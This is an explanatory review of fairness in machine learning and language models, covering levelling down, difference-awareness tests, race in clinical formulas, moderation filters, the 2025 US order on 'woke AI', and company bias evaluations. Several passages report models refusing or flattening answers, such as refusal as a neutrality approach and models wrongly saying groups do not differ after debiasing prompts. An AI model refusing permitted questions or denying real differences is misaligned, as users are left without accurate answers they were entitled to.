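Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by lowering one group's rate instead of raising the other's. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it is a normal result of how developers enforce fairness. Most methods select the most accurate model whose gap is small enough, and lowering one group's rate often reduces accuracy less than raising the other's.

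Suppose a program moves 100 white patients, each with a 55 per cent chance of cancer, from "high risk" to "low risk". It misses 55 more cancers but raises 45 fewer false alarms, so it makes 10 more errors overall. Now suppose it instead moves 100 Black patients, each with a 30 per cent chance of cancer, from "low risk" to "high risk". It finds 30 more cancers but raises 70 more false alarms, so it makes 40 more errors overall. A method that counts all errors equally will choose the first change, even though a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

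In practice these methods usually raise one group's rate and lower the other's. They might equalise the two rates at 80 per cent, so that the program finds 100 more cancers in Black patients and 100 fewer in white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to the second change, because missing a white patient's cancer doesn't help anybody find a Black patient's. It would be different if a hospital had a fixed number of places on a treatment programme, since giving one to a Black patient would mean taking it from someone else.

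They ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps by helping one group and hurting the other. The group that was hurt wasn't always the more powerful one. When they used Fairlearn to equalise the share of negative cases classified correctly, women had the better rate at first, so the method lowered it. They also cite an image recognition study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates but lowered the average rate for every group, including the people they were supposed to help.

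A developer can easily overlook this because fairness reports often give only the difference between two groups. A gap that falls from 20 points to zero looks the same whether both rates end up at 90% or at 70%. Publishing both groups' rates from before and after the change would expose the problem with no extra effort.

Philosophers have long argued about levelling down. A strict egalitarian, who values only equality, must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off than others. Few egalitarians go that far, and most also care how well people's lives go. Still, making things worse for some can have a purpose. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which treated everyone alike but still insulted Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, also took something away from everyone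 when it stopped issuing marriage licences, but it did so temporarily, in support of same-sex couples, while the courts decided whether they could marry. Lowering a detection rate with a fairness toolkit serves no such purpose.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum were 85 per cent, the program would find 150 more cancers in Black patients, and the rate for white patients could stay at 90 per cent. They tested this on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, where the original model gave positive predictions to men much more often than to women. Raising the minimum brought the women's rate up to the men's without changing the men's. For a given gap between the groups, it usually reduced accuracy more than the ordinary method did. These results come from the data used to fit the model, so performance on new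 people could be worse.

A minimum rate doesn't make the program better at recognising cancer. To meet it, the program has to label more people "high risk", so more healthy people get scans they don't need. A program could reach 100 per cent by calling everybody high risk, so developers would also have to set a limit on false alarms. Better records from Black patients could improve detection without adding unnecessary scans, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to consider remedies like that before they adjust a threshold.

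### Ignoring differences that matter

In the United States, a shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads may generally refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it has to make reasonable allowance for religious dress such as a hijab. Someone who treats the two alike will get the law wrong, and a Muslim applicant who trusts their answer could give up a right she has.

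In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recognise differences between groups. They had noticed Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

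Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups alike. The first score, difference awareness, is the share of questions in the first half that a model gets right. The second, contextual awareness, is

(correct answers that single out a group) / (those answers + answers that wrongly single out a group in the other half).

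If a model correctly singles out a group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly does so in 400 of the second 1,000, both scores are 0.6. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness, although it gets all of the second 1,000 right.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, scored between 0.95 and 1 on popular older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. They then gave three of the larger models prompts meant to reduce bias, such as a reminder to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The only exception was the set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have made models more willing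 to grant asylum to one group than to refuse both.

Half of the sets cover factual matters such as law and employment, where whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on values. The other half do depend on values. One set is about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of Black Americans among management analysts. The expected answer is yes if they are under-represented, but people who oppose affirmative action would disagree. The prompts had much larger effects on the questions about values, but the smaller drops on factual questions are better evidence of harm because they don't depend on accepting the researchers' politics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users with different values may prefer different sets.

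*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four value-based sets with newer models. The table shows the difference-awareness scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The second and third columns give its scores when it had to answer a second time.

| Questions about | First answer | Told to be unbiased | Question merely repeated | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
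| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 43.6% |
| Help for under-represented groups | 76.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 89.7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 55.8% |

Telling the model to be unbiased made its answers much worse, but repeating the question without any instruction did about as much damage. Perhaps the repetition signalled that the first answer was wrong, and the model switched to the safest option. The wording did matter for Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored 45.5 per cent on harmful assumptions at first, 45.2 when the question was repeated and 2.0 when told to be unbiased. Researchers who compare only the answers before and after a debiasing prompt can therefore attribute to the prompt an effect that any second question would have caused.

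Zhang and colleagues think models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. Their two-step method has the model assess whether group membership matters in the case before answering. It gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

Part of that gain came from singling out groups too often. On the questions about under-represented groups, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered 96.7 per cent of the time, when it should have done so half the time. The two-step method reduced how often it correctly treated both groups alike, from about 44 per cent of the cases that called for it to about 14 per cent. Telling a model to notice differences more or less often doesn't teach it which differences matter. Wang and colleagues had already found that prompts encouraging difference awareness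 led models to single out groups too often.

### Race in medical formulas

In medicine, both ignoring a group difference and assuming one can lead to deaths. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines predictions of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults from the American South, 69 per cent of them Black. Doctors often screen people earlier if a close relative has had the disease. Black participants were less likely than white ones to report an affected relative (5.9 per cent against 8.4) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2 against 4.4), but a slightly higher proportion of them developed the cancer within ten years.

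After adjusting for age, a reported family history of cancer raised the odds of cancer by 74 per cent for white participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants. An algorithm that can't use race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it underestimates the risk for Black patients with no recorded history, many of whom may have relatives whose illnesses were never recorded.

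The researchers built two versions of the algorithm, one without race and one that could weight family history differently for Black and white participants. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Black people made up 66.1 per cent of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk when the algorithm left out race, and 74.4 per cent when it included race. If doctors used such a ranking to decide whom to screen, removing race would mean fewer screenings for Black people, the group with more cancer.

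However, the algorithm barely improved at ranking people by risk. The chance that it ranked a Black participant who later got cancer above one who didn't rose from 60.8 to 61.1 per cent. The benefit came almost entirely from correcting the overall level of risk predicted for each group.

Missing records can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose 10 per cent of people have an affected relative, which raises their risk from 1 to 2 per cent, and doctors record only half of these relatives. People with a recorded relative would still have a 2 per cent risk, compared with about 1.05 per cent for everyone else. Recorded family history would therefore still help predict cancer, but among Black participants it didn't. Zink and colleagues mention inaccurate reports, other causes of cancer that may have hidden the effect, and unequal access to screening as possible explanations. They found similar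 results when they controlled for income, education and insurance, and when they coded family history differently.

A formula for kidney function shows the opposite danger. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the formula raised Black patients' results by about 16 per cent, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more of the waste product that the test measures. A higher result means healthier kidneys. If a transplant list accepted patients with a result of 20 or lower, a white patient with a result of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test would get 20.9 and be turned away. The adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants for Black patients.

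Medical societies have since been removing race from their formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of an American Thoracic Society panel, which decided in 2023 that doctors shouldn't consider race when interpreting tests for lung disease, because Black patients were going undiagnosed.

These cases don't support a general rule for or against using race. In the cancer study, researchers could compare predictions with who fell ill, and the predictions were better when they included race. The kidney adjustment relied on a guess about muscle that critics say lacked good evidence. Zink and colleagues warn that their own result may not carry over to other diseases, and that adjusting for race can make things worse if the algorithm learns from a biased target, as the hospital algorithm did by predicting costs. They would rather have accurate family histories for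 everyone, which might make much of the adjustment unnecessary.

### What causes the harm

In these cases, people who wanted safer or fairer systems harmed the groups they meant to help. Waseem and colleagues argued that the search for objectivity can harm marginalised groups by presenting a dominant group's outlook as if everyone shared it, but most of the harm in these cases had more ordinary causes.

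Poor measurement explains much of this harm. The comments used to detoxify GPT-2 had misleading labels, a banned word is a crude sign that a web page is harmful, and the kidney formula replaced a measurement with a guess. In a section headed "Towards Bias-Free Detoxification", Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation and training methods that can cope with flawed labels. Waseem and colleagues would reject the phrase "bias-free", and they would be right if it means free of any viewpoint, but the advice doesn't depend on the phrase. Developers could relabel the AAE comments with help from fluent speakers, detoxify the model again and see whether the gap in perplexity shrinks. Xu and colleagues didn't run that experiment, and they admit that existing debiasing methods are far from perfect.

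Other harms come from choosing the wrong criterion. A hospital could measure its detection rates perfectly and still make them equal by missing more cancers. A test that rewards identical answers about every group will penalise a model that correctly states where employment law treats groups differently. Better data won't fix a wrong criterion. Developers have to ask what equality is meant to achieve in each case, which is a question about values.

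If a false claim of neutrality caused the harm, the harm would shrink once people stopped making the claim. That is hard to show for levelling down. If a hospital announced that its equal detection rates reflected its own values, its program would miss just as many cancers. The explanation is more plausible for debiasing prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can tell a model to be "unbiased" without working out what an unbiased answer would be. If developers had to list the differences the model should respect, they would probably notice that the law on religious dress is one of them.

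Claims of neutrality can also prolong a harm. A hospital manager who reads that a program has "no bias" has little reason to ask whether detection got worse, and a developer who believes a list of banned words is neutral is unlikely to count whose writing it removes. Stranisci and colleagues similarly criticise guardrails that impose a "view from nowhere", and ask developers to publish how often their word lists flag text about each group. These cases support this part of the harm claim best, though none of the studies measured how much longer a harm lasts when people believe the system is neutral.

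### The harm of doing nothing

Marginalised groups are frequent targets of abuse, so the removal of harmless text is not enough reason by itself for the newspaper to switch its filter off. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an independent assessment that Facebook commissioned of its role in Myanmar, which concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

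They also measured both kinds of failure together by testing five openly available systems in eleven languages. The tests included harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote it to argue against it, and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. These are some of their results for English and Hindi written in Latin letters.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
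|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The word list contained Hindi words only in Hindi's own script, so it recognised none of the Hindi it checked. It never flagged a harmless Hindi sentence, but it also failed to protect Hindi speakers from harmful ones. An auditor who counted only wrongful removals would think Hindi speakers were treated best of all.

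The English results are more encouraging. The larger Qwen3Guard model made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the smaller one, so developers don't always have to harm one group more to harm another less. But the larger model was no better at catching hate in romanised Hindi, so general improvements don't help everyone. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, and the team tested the guardrails on a slightly different task from the one they were made for. However, the test sentences and the systems are public, so anyone can check the results.

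Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect also gives that dialect's speakers less protection. Suppose the newspaper receives 450 harmless comments and 50 abusive ones in AAE, many of the abusive ones aimed at other AAE speakers. The filter now hides 90 of the harmless comments and misses 10 of the abusive ones. With a higher threshold, it would hide only 18 harmless comments but miss 30 abusive ones. The change spares 72 harmless comments and lets through 20 more abusive ones, so it is worth making only if letting an abusive comment through is less than 3.6 times as bad as hiding a harmless one. The editor should ask AAE-speaking readers whether it is, since both errors mostly harm them. Having fluent speakers relabel the training comments might avoid this trade-off, with the filter hiding only 18 harmless comments and still missing only 10 abusive ones.

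## Political neutrality as a requirement for language models

A newspaper can choose its own standard of fairness for a comment filter. In July 2025 the US government made neutrality the standard for companies that want to sell it language models.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).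 Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The supporters' best example is Google's Gemini, which made inaccurate pictures of historical figures in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The order doesn't name Gemini, but it describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. It also mentions a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

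Supporters can also cite a study by Stanford political economy professor Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics (Harrison, 2025). Perceptions don't prove a slant, but the Democrats had no partisan reason to report one. Also, a government that serves people of every party has good reason not to buy software that promotes one of them.

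Critics can base their case on the order's wording. Its opening section describes DEI as including the distortion of facts about race or sex, which hardly anybody would defend. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages tied to traits such as race and sex can combine. Americans disagree about how far these concepts describe their country. By classing one side's concepts as dogma and naming none of the other side's, the order takes a position in that disagreement. Critics can also cite Trump's remarks when he signed it. He told his audience that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

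The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official asks a model why Black patients at an American hospital cost less than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that discrimination by doctors was one possible reason. A model that leaves this out is less truthful, but one that includes it may be using a concept on the list. A defender of the order could reasonably reply that the list appears only in the opening section, and that reporting a researcher's explanation isn't manipulation. But the order never defines "ideological dogma" or "partisan", so suppliers have little besides the list to guide them.

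The order also lets suppliers meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This is close to Haraway's view that people should admit where they are looking from.

### From the order to the contracts

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask suppliers for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the system prompt or the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance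 sets no pass mark. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for barely scrutinising existing contracts. Both descriptions are fair, since the guidance mostly requires documentation.

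Agencies then had to turn the principles into purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) made its procedures mandatory in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, published two drafts of a contract clause before settling on a third version, changing suppliers' duty each time.

| Text | Supplier's duty | Ideological content |
|---|---|---|
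| Order, July 2025 | Sell only models that follow both principles | Banned, with DEI as the example |
| Draft clause, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that they do | Banned, with DEI as the example |
| Draft clause, June 2026 | "Ensure" that they do | Banned, with no example |
| Final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | No ban, but the government may test for it |

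*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the June draft was stricter than the March one only on neutrality. The June draft also let the government test models without notice, using benchmarks that it could keep secret until it penalised a supplier. Companies objected, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade group's complaint that contractors who merely run somebody else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

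GSA's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

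The Pentagon, by contrast, calls compliance with the order and the guidance mandatory in a memo of 20 October, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memo also gives buyers model contract language for enforcing both principles. At the end of 2026, the order and the budget office's guidance both remain in force, but how much neutrality a supplier has to promise depends on which part of the government is buying.

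### Eight ways to be roughly neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can fully achieve it. A moderate answer is still a political position, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers add further bias. Because answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

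These arguments show that no model is neutral about everything, but they are less convincing for narrow questions. A model that gives every user the correct address of a polling station doesn't favour either party, and Fisher and colleagues themselves say a model should simply answer questions about how to vote.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They judge each approach by five criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user control. None meets all five. The table applies the eight approaches to the question "Should people have to show photo ID to vote?"

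| Approximation | Result for the sample question | Missing qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It explains which documents count as photo ID | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
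| Uniform neutrality | It gives users in Texas and Vermont the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It agrees with each user | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | It may take a side, but its developer publishes its general slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different companies' models take different sides | Safety, clarity |

Some of these pull in opposite directions. If *M*(*x*|*K*) is a model's answer to question *x* from a user with background *K*, uniform neutrality requires

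*M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*)

for any other background *L*. Reflective neutrality requires the two answers to differ whenever the users' politics do. A developer who moves towards one moves away from the other, so "more neutral" has no single meaning until somebody picks a version.

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing among the first four. It leads to reasonable pluralism for the photo ID question, because the question calls for an opinion, doesn't force the model to take a side, concerns a subject with several widely debated views, and is narrow enough for a balanced overview.

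How well that works depends on how the model handles the facts. Suppose investigators in one state have found 5 cases of impersonation in 10 million votes, and that 4 per cent of white voters and 8 per cent of Black voters have no photo ID. An answer that gave equal space to "impersonation is common" and "impersonation is rare" would look balanced, but half of it would be wrong. A better answer would state the figures and then describe the remaining disagreement. Some people think a small burden on voters is worth it if the rule makes the public trust elections. Others think that turning away a few thousand eligible voters is far worse than missing five fraudulent ones. The tree assigns one method to the whole question, but a developer could split the question so that the model answers the factual parts directly and presents several views on the rest.

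The tree's result also depends on what people are debating at the time. Fisher and colleagues give "Should we have slavery?" as an example of a question with little or no debate, which a model can answer directly. In the United States of 1850, the same tree would have led to a balanced overview.

### How companies measure it

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own models in the autumn after the order. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The companies had a commercial reason to do well, because agencies can ask suppliers for this kind of evidence.

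OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
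- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of at most 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged liberal prompts drew more bias than charged conservative ones. The difference could come from the models, or from OpenAI's staff having written more provocative liberal prompts.

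OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The rate could be much higher among political answers, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to a tenth of those. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero for bias, so by its own test nobody has yet produced a perfectly objective set of answers.

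Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

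| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models scored too close together to rank. GPT-5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed and tested GPT-5 without one. Gemini had no such prompt either, though, and came first. Separate measures gave different results. Llama 4 mentioned opposing views in 31 per cent of its answers, nearly as often as Grok 4 (34 per cent), while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent.

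Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 repeat part of it. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between models shows that the grading is consistent, but the models could share a slant. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in some of the disagreements, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer was helpful and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked. Fisher and colleagues would call that avoidance, and count it as a way of approximating neutrality.

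The companies' definitions differ as well. A model that warmly agreed with every angry user, liberal or conservative, could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because its answers could match each other in depth and evidence. OpenAI's grader would penalise all of those answers for amplifying the user's stance. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that it chose its criteria as a "happy medium" between catching bias and setting an impossible standard. In a 2026 update before the US midterm elections, it again described its aim as treating different viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

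### When equal treatment is unequal

A paired test works best on questions of value. If a user requests the best case for or against photo ID, there is no reason for one essay to be less thorough than the other. But some of Anthropic's prompts are about what research supports a position. If ten good studies support one side and two support the other, an accurate model will give unequal answers, and a grader looking for similar strength of evidence may mark it down. A model could avoid the penalty by overstating the weaker case, but that would breach the first principle of the US order to satisfy the second.

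False balance can be especially harmful to a marginalised group when the group itself is the subject of dispute. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, offered several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers. (GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with it only 75 per cent of the time in a small sample across all the question types.) Presenting a right as one opinion among several does little harm to people whose rights nobody disputes. Fisher and colleagues also warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. As with the law on religious dress at work, the user needs the correct answer, even if the subject is politically sensitive.

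Equal treatment of opposing views does not always favour the powerful. In a country where nine people in ten oppose same-sex marriage, a model that gave the best arguments on both sides would give gay people a far better hearing than one that followed public opinion. People campaigning for a minority also need to know the strongest arguments against their position. Equal treatment does harm mainly when it presents a settled fact or an established legal right as a matter of opinion. In real conflicts of value, it often protects the weaker side, although someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

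### Rules that ask for less bias

Another part of the US government, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already accepted in 2022 that nobody can reduce the risk of bias in an AI system to zero. Its Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends identifying, measuring and managing bias instead. It also warns against looking only at data and algorithms, because bias comes from institutions and human judgement too.

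The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar idea a legal duty. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Developers must check the data for these systems for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

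These duties are compatible with NIST's view, because a developer can be required to look for and reduce bias without having to promise that none remains. They are also easier to check than a duty to be neutral, since discrimination law defines which differences in treatment are unlawful. But that law is a product of political choices, and the duties don't cover most political conversations with a chatbot.

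Vought's guidance lets American agencies ask a supplier about any change it made to a model to comply with another government's regulations. If a developer that sells in both Europe and the United States adjusts a hiring model to meet the European duty to reduce discrimination, an American agency could ask about that adjustment when it checks the model for ideological bias.

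## Alternatives to removing bias

Rules like the European ones leave much of the work on bias to the companies that build the models. Some critics would rather have developers describe their systems than promise to fix them. Others want affected people to help design the systems, or want to change or drop the decisions the systems are used for. Perspectivism, which keeps annotators' differing judgements, is another alternative. In the example of the newspaper's filter, which hides 20 per cent of harmless AAE comments and 2 per cent of harmless mainstream ones, each proposal should be judged by what it would do for the people whose comments are hidden.

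### Describing the data and its makers

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that anyone who publishes a language dataset should also publish a description of where it came from. One of their examples describes about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem, first author of the 2021 paper, had collected and labelled with others for research on hate speech.

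| Part of the data statement | Entry for the tweets |
|---|---|
| Reason for choosing these texts | To study hate speech, using search terms from feminist Facebook groups and the researchers' intuition |
| Variety of language | Mainstream Australian and American English, perhaps others |
| Writers | Over 1,500 accounts, probably mostly white adults |
| Annotators | 1,065 crowd workers, about whom little is known, and 16 experts with knowledge of feminism |
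| Situation | 2013 to 2015, with about 23% of tweets reacting to one Australian TV show |
| Topics | Mostly Islam in the racist tweets, and the TV show in many of the sexist ones |
| Other | Not applicable |

According to the full statement, only one of the 16 experts was a native English speaker, and none gave their ethnicity as Black. A newspaper planning to train its filter on these labels would have good reason to test it on AAE first.

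Bender and Friedman wrote that nobody could test the effects of data statements in advance, so they imagined some. In one scenario, a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts an American program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets. It works badly because one component was trained on edited British and American English and throws out most local tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have warned the hospital. In another scenario, a research association makes the statements compulsory, and researchers produce fewer new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement.

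They also cite a real case in which a program underrated reviews of Mexican restaurants. The key to finding the cause was knowing that the program's word vectors came from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. The case shows that knowing where data came from can help diagnose bias, but it doesn't show how often people would use that information.

A positionality statement describes the designers and how their backgrounds may have affected their choices. Bender and Friedman suggest that the people who selected the texts could describe themselves in the "Other" section of a data statement, but their own example leaves that section empty, even though the researchers had picked some search terms by intuition. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* proposes a fuller method that guides researchers before, during and after they write a data statement and has them document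 the context they work in.

There is little evidence on whether positionality statements change how anyone builds or uses a model. The studies of annotators also give reason to doubt that they do, since race or sex alone was a poor predictor of how a person would label a comment. AAE speakers would learn much more from an editor's statement that "I count every use of the n-word as abuse" than from "I am a white man from London".

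### Describing the model

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards, which are documents of one or two pages that describe how a finished model behaves. A card covers who made the model, which uses they intended and ruled out, what data they used, and which measures and thresholds they chose. It also gives the model's performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

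A gap affecting people with a combination of characteristics can disappear when each characteristic is counted separately. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, was part of a failed lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it had many women in its offices and many Black people in its factories, but the women in the offices were white and the Black people in the factories were men.

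One of the two sample cards covers Perspective, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues later criticised. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The card didn't cause this improvement, because users had complained and Perspective's team had changed the model before the card was written. Mitchell and colleagues hope that writing cards from the start would reveal such faults sooner.

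The card also left out the problem with dialect. The model's makers tested it by putting words for different groups into template sentences, so a newspaper would have learned nothing about AAE from the results. A card can include only the gaps that somebody thought to measure, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers.

These documents don't change the model, so they help only when somebody acts on them. If the newspaper publishes its error rates, the filter will still hide 20 per cent of harmless AAE comments. An editor who sees a rival filter with a rate of 6 per cent can buy that one. She could also follow Perspective's card, which rules out fully automated moderation. If moderators checked each comment the filter flagged before it was hidden, and caught three-quarters of the filter's mistakes, the newspaper would hide 5 per cent of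 harmless AAE comments instead of 20, using the same model.

Readers can't choose another filter, but they can use published error rates to support a complaint. Waseem and colleagues wanted designers to account for whom their models penalise. Publishing separate error rates for each group does this more directly than describing the designers.

### Giving affected people a say

Participatory design began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. At the newspaper, it could mean inviting speakers of African American English (AAE) to take part before the editor has decided what counts as abuse. Harding similarly advises starting research from the lives of marginalised people.

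Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, tried a community audit with 16 queer people at an AI conference. They worked in four groups, and each group considered one kind of system:

- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that shows adverts based on what users confide
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images
- the work of labelling hateful content to train such filters.

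The groups had 30 minutes to list possible harms at each stage, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. They sorted the harms under four headings: content (what a system shows or removes), conduct (the behaviour it encourages), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms people have to accept). Then they compared their answers.

All four groups traced harms to how developers define the problem and collect data. The group that examined the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and wanted a way to report wrongful removals and get a prompt answer. The group that examined labelling worried that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture would mark drag performances or health advice as harmful. It proposed replacing the choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" with several separate labels.

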